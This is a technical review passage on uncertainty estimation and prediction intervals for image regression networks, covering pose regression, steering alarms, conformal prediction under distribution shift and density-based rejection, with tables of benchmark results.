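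Newer regressors fill the gaps around the route with synthetic views. *PoseCompass* (2026) describes a system that builds a 3D model from the training photographs and selects useful new views from about 10,000 candidates per scene. The candidates lie up to 20 cm and 10° from existing poses indoors, and up to 1.5 m and 4° outdoors. These views should help with small departures from the route, but they don't cover larger ones. A survey, *Video Understanding* (2026), still describes absolute pose regression as often less accurate than matching, and as similar to retrieval unless the training views are dense or the network has strong prior information about the scene.

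### Camera rotation beyond the training angles

Peretroukhin, Wagstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Regression of Rotations using Quaternion Averaging and a Deep Multi-Headed Network*, tested uncertainty estimates on viewpoints deliberately chosen outside the training range. Their system, HydraNet, works like an ensemble but needs less computation. A single body extracts features, and 25 heads, each with its own random starting weights, predict the rotation. HydraNet averages these predictions by adding up the quaternions and rescaling the sum to unit length. The disagreement between heads measures epistemic uncertainty, and another head predicts aleatoric uncertainty.

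In one simulation, a camera viewed a flat grid of 36 landmarks from points on a hemisphere. The network was trained on viewing angles up to 60° from the centre and tested on angles up to 80°. Beyond 60°, the disagreement grew along with the error, while the aleatoric part of the uncertainty stayed about the same. This is the desired response, but the input was noisy landmark coordinates, so the network did not have to extract anything from pixels.

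Peretroukhin and colleagues judged the uncertainty from plots with bounds of ±3σ, which is a lenient test. If σ were a third too small, those bounds would still contain about 95% of Gaussian errors.

On the 7 Scenes photographs, HydraNet's mean orientation errors ranged from 6.3° to 14.9°. It did worse than a 2017 version of PoseNet in six of the seven scenes, but the comparison may be unfair. The paper presents both sets of figures as means, whereas Sattler and colleagues list the same PoseNet results as medians, which are usually lower because a few very large errors affect them less.

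In a third test, HydraNet estimated how much a car's camera turned between video frames, using recordings from the KITTI driving dataset. The mean errors were between 0.1° and 0.2°, and the total uncertainty rose in turns, where the largest errors occurred. Nearly all of this uncertainty came from the aleatoric head, and the disagreement between heads stayed small. Peretroukhin and colleagues suspect that the heads can disagree less when the inputs are images than when they are landmark coordinates. The test drives may also have been too similar to the training drives to cause much disagreement.

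The uncertainties were still useful for combining HydraNet with a conventional system that tracks points in stereo images. Weighting each system's estimates by their uncertainty reduced the average position error over a 3.7 km drive from 27.9 to 9.9 m. On a 5.1 km drive, the error fell only from 64.7 to 50.2 m.

### Models trained on many scenes

Feed-forward 3D reconstruction models do not need retraining for each place. They estimate the camera poses and the 3D shape of a scene from a set of photographs in one pass. One of them, VGGT, can process hundreds of views. These models locate the cameras relative to one another, so their scores are not directly comparable with PoseNet's errors on a fixed map.

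Large-scale training seems to have helped most with changes in light. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) compares VGGT with a matching system that combines the SuperGlue network with RANSAC. The researchers relit scenes to make them darker, brighter, lit from above or coloured, sometimes changing only one image of a pair. They measured how far matching points lay from where the estimated cameras implied they should be, and counted errors above 10 px as failures.

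VGGT's median error hardly changed with the lighting, while SuperGlue was more sensitive and failed more often. The researchers attribute VGGT's robustness to strong colour changes in its training images. But the median covers only successful cases, and VGGT failed more often under extreme lighting. The hardest cases were light from above, which removed the shadows, and neon or rainbow lighting, which made colours inconsistent.

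Viewpoint remains a problem for some of these models. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) tested them with cameras covering a growing arc around an object. With wide arcs, VGGT and Pi3X produced inconsistent shapes and surfaces that the photographs did not support. VGGT-Ω was more robust, as it had been with sideways photographs. This suggests that newer models handle changes in viewpoint better, though *3R-Adapter* (2026) describes existing models of this kind as having limited robustness to distribution shift.

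Common benchmarks may make the models look more robust than they are. *UAVLight* (2025) points out that most of them contain scenes that were each photographed within minutes, under nearly constant light. Its dataset repeats drone flights at different times of day, which separates the effect of light from that of viewpoint. The models' confidence scores may not reveal their errors either, as the test with sideways photographs showed for Depth Anything 3.

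### Steering from noisy images

A steering network maps an image of the road to a steering angle. Its errors can build up because a wrong angle moves the car and changes the next image. Loquercio and colleagues tested their combination of dropout and assumed density filtering (ADF) on this task with the Udacity dataset, which has about 70,000 images from six recordings. They kept one recording for testing.

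The noise test added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the images but kept the noise variance that ADF assumes at 0.01. The table gives the average log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Method | Noise variance 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropout | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| ADF | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Dropout with Gaussian head | 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Dropout with ADF | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

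Loquercio and colleagues conclude that their method copes with increasing noise better than the others. That is true at the highest noise level, but at the middle level both dropout and ADF alone scored higher. Their method's score also fell more between the lowest and highest levels (0.84) than dropout's did (0.64).

They also point out that their method scored best when the assumed noise matched the real noise. This is weak evidence that matching the noise helps, because the match occurred at the lowest noise level, where the other three methods also scored best. A stronger test would keep the images at a noise variance of 0.1 and compare assumed variances of 0.01 and 0.1.

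The table cannot show whether the uncertainty rose enough to match the error, because the log-likelihood depends on both. A fall of 0.84 would mean that the error had grown 2.3 times if the uncertainty had matched it at every level, but a smaller increase in error could have produced the same fall if the uncertainty had risen too little.

### Warnings before a failure

Engineers hope to use steering uncertainty to decide when a car should slow down or hand over control. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) gives the example of a network trained only on motorways and then used on a dirt track. The network will still return a steering angle, but its uncertainty should be high. According to a summary in *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning Model for Secure and Trustworthy Channel Estimation* (2023), the 2018 paper found significantly higher uncertainty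 for wrong steering decisions than for correct ones.

A difference in averages is not enough for a good alarm, because failures are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 moments of driving come just before a failure, an alarm that catches nine of them and goes off in 1% of the others gives about 100 false warnings. More than 90% of its warnings are false, so a driver would soon learn to ignore it.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a much better result in simulated driving. The researchers calculated uncertainty while the car drove and tested whether it warned of dangerous behaviour. Deep ensembles detected most failures with no false alarms, even with fairly few networks. This agrees with the squares test, where ensembles often tracked the error better than dropout did. The driving test also matches the purpose of an alarm,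 which is to warn of a failure by the car rather than an error in a single image.

A simulator can repeat dangerous situations safely, but it may not reproduce the glare, dirt and sensor noise of a real camera. A limited test may also miss false alarms that would occur in use. For example, an alarm that never goes off in 300 safe drives could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 1% per drive.

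The car's computer also limits the choice of method. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) estimated steering uncertainty with 64 dropout passes per image in a simulator, but with only 16 on a small physical car so that the car could process about 20 images per second. With fewer passes, the estimated spread varies more by chance. For Gaussian outputs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 18% with 16 passes and 9% with 64. An alarm threshold chosen in the simulator may therefore produce more false alarms on the car, even if the road looks the same.

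## Whether prediction intervals hold and rejection helps

Engineers usually set interval widths and alarm thresholds using labelled images that resemble the training set. These settings can fail if the network's errors change on occluded, rotated or noisy images. For example, the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction depends on a condition that such perturbations often break.

### Split conformal prediction

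Split conformal prediction adds prediction intervals to any trained regressor. An engineer records the network's absolute error on each image in a calibration set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. For 90% intervals, the engineer chooses a value q so that about 90% of these errors are at most q. Each new image then gets the interval ŷ ± q, where ŷ is the network's prediction.

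Suppose a position regressor makes these errors on nine calibration images, in pixels:

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5

With n calibration images, q is the error with rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Here that is the ninth-smallest error, 2.5 px. If a new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It exceeds 2.5 px only if it is the largest of the ten, which has a 10% probability. The interval therefore contains the true position with 90% probability, however inaccurate the network is.

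This argument requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that any of the ten images could equally well have been the new one. A perturbation that affects only the new images breaks this condition. If an occluding object triples every error, nine occluded images have errors of 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7, 3.3, 4.2, 5.4 and 7.5 px. An interval of ±2.5 px covers only four of them, or 44%. The interval is no wider than before, so the user gets no warning.

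Adding perturbed images to the calibration set restores the guarantee for that mixture of images. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 px on clean images and 3 px on perturbed ones. If the calibration set has many images, half of each kind, q is about 3.8 px. Coverage is then 90% overall, but nearly 100% on clean images and only 80% on perturbed ones.

### Quantile regression

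Quantile regression lets the width vary from image to image. The network has two outputs, trained to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label for each image. Training uses the pinball loss, which for the upper output u is

0.95(y − u) if y > u, and 0.05(u − y) otherwise

The loss is 19 times as large when the upper limit is 1 px too low as when it is 1 px too high. It is therefore lowest when 19 times as many labels lie below the limit as above it, which puts the limit at the 95% quantile. The lower limit uses the same loss with the two weights swapped.

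A calibration set can correct these limits too. For a predicted interval from l to u, the score of a calibration image is

E = max(l − y, y − u)

If the interval runs from 40 to 50 px, a label of 53 px gives a score of 3 and a label of 46 px gives −4. The engineer moves both limits outwards by the 90% quantile of these scores, or inwards if that quantile is negative. This correction has the same guarantee as split conformal prediction, under the same assumption of exchangeability.

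### A benchmark of twelve image datasets

In 2023, Gustafsson and colleagues tested how well such intervals hold under distribution shift. Their benchmark has eight image regression datasets, two synthetic and six real, and four variants of the synthetic ones bring the total to 12. Each image is 64 × 64 px and has one label, and the training sets contain between 6,592 and 20,614 images.

All the networks were ResNet34s. Five of the ten methods always return an interval: split conformal prediction, an ensemble of five plain networks, a Gaussian head, an ensemble of five networks with Gaussian heads, and quantile regression. The researchers adjusted every method's intervals to have exactly 90% coverage on validation images, which resembled the training images. The table shows coverage on the test images, in percent.

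| Dataset | Change from training to test | Conformal | Plain ensemble | Gaussian head | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells | none | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells-Tails | counts of 50–150 to 1–200 | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells-Gap | adds counts of 50–150 | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| ChairAngle | none | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | angles of 15–75° to 0–90° | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
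| ChairAngle-Gap | adds angles of 30–60° | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| AssetWealth | different African countries | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| VentricularVolume | contracted to filled heart chambers | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| BrainTumourPixels | different scans, split at random | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| SkinLesionPixels | Austria to Australia | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | different hospitals and staining | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
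| AerialBuildingPixels | American cities to rural Austria | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Coverage was close to 90% on the two datasets without a shift, but no method reached 90% on any dataset with a real shift. The results were similar for 80% and 95% intervals. Coverage fell each time the researchers widened the range of test labels.

The synthetic results imply that the intervals failed almost completely beyond the training range. About two thirds of the ChairAngle-Tails test images have angles within that range. If coverage stayed at 90% for these images, they contribute 60 percentage points to the total coverage. Since the measured total was 61% to 66%, the intervals covered only about 4% to 18% of the angles outside the range. By the same reasoning, coverage was 10% to 27% outside the range in Cells-Tails, and 18% to 51% inside the gaps of the other two datasets. The intervals therefore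 failed less often between training labels than beyond them.

The methods' usual order was reversed on HistologyNucleiPixels. Gustafsson and colleagues say it is unclear why methods whose intervals vary in width struggled there, but the plain ensemble's intervals also vary, and it reached 81% coverage. The three methods that did badly all use networks trained to output a variance or quantiles, so the new staining may have distorted those outputs in particular.

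These shifts are in the range of the labels and the location and source of the images. The benchmark does not test occlusion, rotation or noise, and its numbers do not carry over to them. For example, noise leaves the range of labels unchanged, while much of the loss on the synthetic data came from labels outside that range. Calibration on ordinary images does not protect coverage when errors grow, and this finding does carry over. On most of the datasets, a larger increase in error from validation to test went with a larger coverage error. Measuring how much a perturbation increases the error therefore gives an engineer a rough indication of how far to distrust the intervals.

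### Rejecting images by feature density

The benchmark's other five methods use selective prediction, which withholds some answers based on an uncertainty score. One such score is feature density. After training, the researchers run the network on every training image and record its feature vector, the 512 numbers that ResNet34 produces before its output layers. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a sum of four bell-shaped clusters, to these vectors to get a density at every point. If a new image's feature vector has a low density, the image is unlike the training images. A simpler score, kNN, is the average distance from the new feature vector to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set.

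Both scores can flag unusual images that get an ordinary predicted variance. Suppose a network has two features, its variance depends only on the first, and the second is close to 0 for every training image. A new image with an ordinary first feature and a value of 10 for the second gets an ordinary variance, but its feature vector is far from those of all the training images. The scores can only flag such an image if the early layers preserve the difference. If those layers give an occluded object the same features as a complete one, neither score can distinguish the two.

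For each score, the researchers set the threshold so that the network answered 95% of validation images. Each cell below gives coverage on the answered test images, then the share answered, both in percent. The last two columns are for the Gaussian ensemble, where "disagreement" is the variance of the five predicted means.

| Dataset | GMM | kNN | Predicted variance | Ensemble, GMM | Ensemble, disagreement |
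|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells-Tails | 89, 54 | 86, 57 | 69, 69 | 88, 54 | 66, 75 |
| Cells-Gap | 89, 49 | 87, 54 | 65, 97 | 90, 49 | 68, 91 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 90, 66 | 86, 70 | 65, 92 | 90, 65 | 75, 77 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 91, 65 | 91, 67 | 69, 98 | 91, 65 | 79, 77 |
| AssetWealth | 85, 94 | 85, 93 | 85, 93 | 87, 94 | 85, 87 |
| VentricularVolume | 75, 71 | 74, 91 | 75, 69 | 80, 65 | 76, 69 |
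| BrainTumourPixels | 88, 97 | 89, 95 | 88, 98 | 87, 99 | 88, 98 |
| SkinLesionPixels | 82, 85 | 81, 93 | 80, 78 | 83, 84 | 82, 78 |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 60, 91 | 61, 85 | 59, 100 | 55, 88 | 56, 95 |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 77, 65 | 65, 84 | 73, 71 | 85, 69 | 84, 57 |

On Cells and ChairAngle, which have no distribution shift, coverage stayed at 90% to 91% and the network made predictions for 95% to 98% of the images, whichever score was used to reject the rest.

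On the shifted synthetic datasets, rejecting images by GMM density worked almost perfectly. The share of images accepted was close to the share with labels in the training range, about half for cells and two thirds for chairs. With predicted variance instead, 97% of the Cells-Gap images were accepted and coverage was 65%.

Density-based rejection helped much less on real images. On VentricularVolume, the GMM score rejected 29% of the images but raised the Gaussian head's coverage only from 73% to 75%. The averages imply that the intervals would have covered about 68% of the rejected heart images, nearly the same share as for the accepted images. On Cells-Tails, the corresponding figure for rejected images was only about 14%. On HistologyNucleiPixels, the score rejected only 9% of the images, although the intervals missed the true value for about two in five.

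Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model. They tried different numbers of clusters and neighbours, another distance measure and a constraint on the network's weights, but none of these helped much.

Rejection can lower coverage. Rejecting images with high disagreement reduced the Gaussian ensemble's coverage on VentricularVolume from 80% to 76%. One likely reason is that these images also get wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the true value. Removing them can reduce the average error but increase the share of remaining intervals that miss the true value.

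The threshold may not carry over to new images either. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes a network that learns when to withhold a prediction. On a bone-age task, a threshold meant to accept 90% of images accepted only 68%. The paper attributes this to the small test set (200 images), but if the true rate were 90%, chance would typically shift the accepted share by only about 2 percentage points. A difference between the validation and test images seems a more likely cause. On a face dataset with about 34,000 test images per fold, the thresholds carried over well.

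### Perturbation as a probe

Deliberately perturbing the image and measuring how much the output changes also gives an uncertainty score. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests three ways to do this without retraining, using networks that predict a value for every pixel.

The first method uses the variance of the outputs for rotated or flipped copies of the image, like "multiple transforms" in the velocimetry test. It needs no access to the network's internals. The second adds Gaussian noise to the features in one layer, and the third randomly sets some of those features to zero. The third method resembles Monte Carlo dropout but works on networks trained without dropout.

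The perturbation has to be tolerable, meaning that it hardly increases the error. Mi and colleagues show why with a bound. Let Y be the true value, Z the output under a random perturbation and C the difference between Y and the average of Z. For any t greater than C,

P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z) / (t − C)²

A strong perturbation increases C and makes the bound less useful. The bound also shows that the method cannot detect an error shared by the perturbed outputs. Suppose these outputs average 5 m for a pixel, with a variance of 0.01 m², while the true depth is 7 m. C is then 2 m, but the small variance does not reflect this error. In practice C is unknown, so the method uses the variance alone.

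The tests covered two networks that sharpen low-resolution images, SRGAN and SRresnet, and one that estimates depth. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and error, averaged over small patches. The uncertainty estimates use eight outputs per image, except for flips in the depth test, which give two, and the trained uncertainty output, which needs one pass.

| Method | SRGAN | SRresnet | Depth |
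|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotations and flips | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Dropout added after training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Noise added to features | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.68 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Trained uncertainty output | 0.57 | 0.65 | not tested |

Mi and colleagues conclude that their methods match or beat those that require training. The results on depth and SRGAN support this, but on SRresnet the trained uncertainty output was clearly better. The comparison with Monte Carlo dropout on depth is also uneven, because the depth network had only one dropout layer, just before its output. The researchers expect that dropout in earlier layers would have done about as well as their own version.

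For depth, they flipped the images horizontally but did not rotate them by 90°. The network relies on floors being at the bottom of the picture, so rotation would have increased its error. Rotation is a better probe for velocimetry, because particle images have no natural upright direction.

Mi and colleagues did not test already corrupted images. A probe could fail on them if the network has reverted to a constant output, since small changes to the image would then barely affect the prediction.

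### Conformal methods on corrupted images

Recent tests of conformal prediction on corrupted images come mostly from classification, where the method returns a set of plausible classes instead of an interval. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a test that used 1,000 clean photographs for calibration and corrupted versions of 49,000 others for evaluation. As the corruption increased, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target.

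Coverage also depends on the type of corruption. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), coverage after calibration on clean images was 84% with moderate brightening and 50% with moderate blur. At the highest severity, it was 75% with brightening, 23% with blur and 5% with low contrast.

Many of the failures at high severity were empty sets, meaning that no class scored well enough to be included. The set was empty for 76% of the images with the lowest contrast. A user who gets an empty set can at least see that something is wrong. A regressor with fixed-width conformal intervals provides no such warning, because it returns ŷ ± q for every image.

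For object pose, Yang and Pavone developed a conformal method whose regions vary in size. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains how it works. The network predicts a position qₖ for each keypoint and a confidence pₖ. The score of a calibration image is the largest value of

pₖ × ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

over its keypoints, where yₖ is the true position. If τ is the calibrated threshold, each keypoint in a new image gets a disk of radius τ/pₖ. Under exchangeability, all the true keypoints lie inside their disks at once with the stated probability.

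The disks grow when confidence falls, which helps if the network assigns low confidence to hidden keypoints. With τ = 4 px, a confidence of 0.8 gives a radius of 5 px and 0.2 gives 20 px. But if the network wrongly places the keypoint on an occluding object with a confidence of 0.9, the radius is only 4.4 px, and the true point may be 30 px away.

Calibrating on occluded images helps as long as future occlusions are similar. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025), for example, uses 200 calibration images from LM-O, a dataset of heavily occluded household objects. Its guarantee applies to the mixture of occlusions in LM-O, which may differ from those a robot encounters elsewhere.

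Overall coverage can also hide large differences between images. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) reports a gap of about 30 percentage points in conditional coverage for body-worn cameras, consistent across 12 participants. The paper proposes regions that adapt to each frame's predicted difficulty.

### Correcting for a shift

Widening the intervals in advance can protect coverage. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) considers shifts that combine small changes to all the data with arbitrary changes to a small share. If a perturbation can increase any error by up to 2 px and change 5% of images arbitrarily, a 90% interval needs the 95% quantile of the clean errors plus 2 px. The engineer must know these limits beforehand. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and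 Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that such methods kept coverage higher on corrupted photographs, but that any fixed allowance eventually proved too small. Larger allowances made the prediction sets larger.

Weighted conformal prediction instead gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new ones. Each example's weight is its probability density under the new conditions divided by its density under the old. The new example also has a weight, and a 90% interval is infinite if the calibration examples hold less than 90% of the total weight. In the earlier example, with nine calibration images and one new image weighted equally, the nine hold exactly 90%. If the new image has three times the weight of each of the others, the nine hold only 75%, so the interval is infinite.

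*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests this method and 11 others on seven datasets, which are tables of measurements and simulation results rather than images. The tasks include predicting concrete strength, power plant output and the remaining life of a jet engine, all with 95% intervals. The paper compares results on ordinary test data with results under a soft shift, which overlaps the training data, and a hard shift. The hard shift lies entirely outside the training range in five datasets and changes the relationship between inputs and labels in the other two.

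Without a shift, all the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the labels on every dataset. Under hard shift, the average coverage of the 11 methods that never reject an input ranged from 40% to 75%. Coverage tended to fall more when error rose more (rank correlation 0.74). A Gaussian process covered every label on one dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of labels.

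The deep ensemble ranked its errors fairly well under hard shift, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between interval width and error. Its intervals tended to be wider where errors were larger, but they were still too narrow, with average coverage of only 60%. Rescaling them could correct this in principle, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on ordinary data would work after a shift.

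Under hard shift, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 85% of the points on average, including every point in three of the seven datasets. On three others, its intervals covered 93% to 97% of the points it answered. On the concrete data, it was unreliable even for the 3% of points it answered, covering only 67% of them. Under soft shift, it also abstained often on small datasets, because a few heavily weighted examples determined the interval. Using the exact weights did not reduce the number of abstentions.

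Images may be a harder case for this method, because a network can often easily distinguish corrupted images from clean ones. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the term "walls" for cases where a classifier separates clean and corrupted features almost completely. Few clean calibration images then resemble the corrupted ones, so there are few useful images to weight.

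Changes that are hard to see in the images are dangerous too. If someone knocks a fixed camera slightly out of alignment, each picture may look ordinary but correspond to a different position than before. Weighting by appearance cannot detect this, so an engineer would need some new labelled images.

Lawal and colleagues also found that conformal intervals can fail even without distribution shift. When measurements from the same jet engines appeared in both the training and calibration sets, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. Video frames pose a similar risk because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Calibrating on whole videos not used in training gives a more realistic estimate of the errors on new videos.
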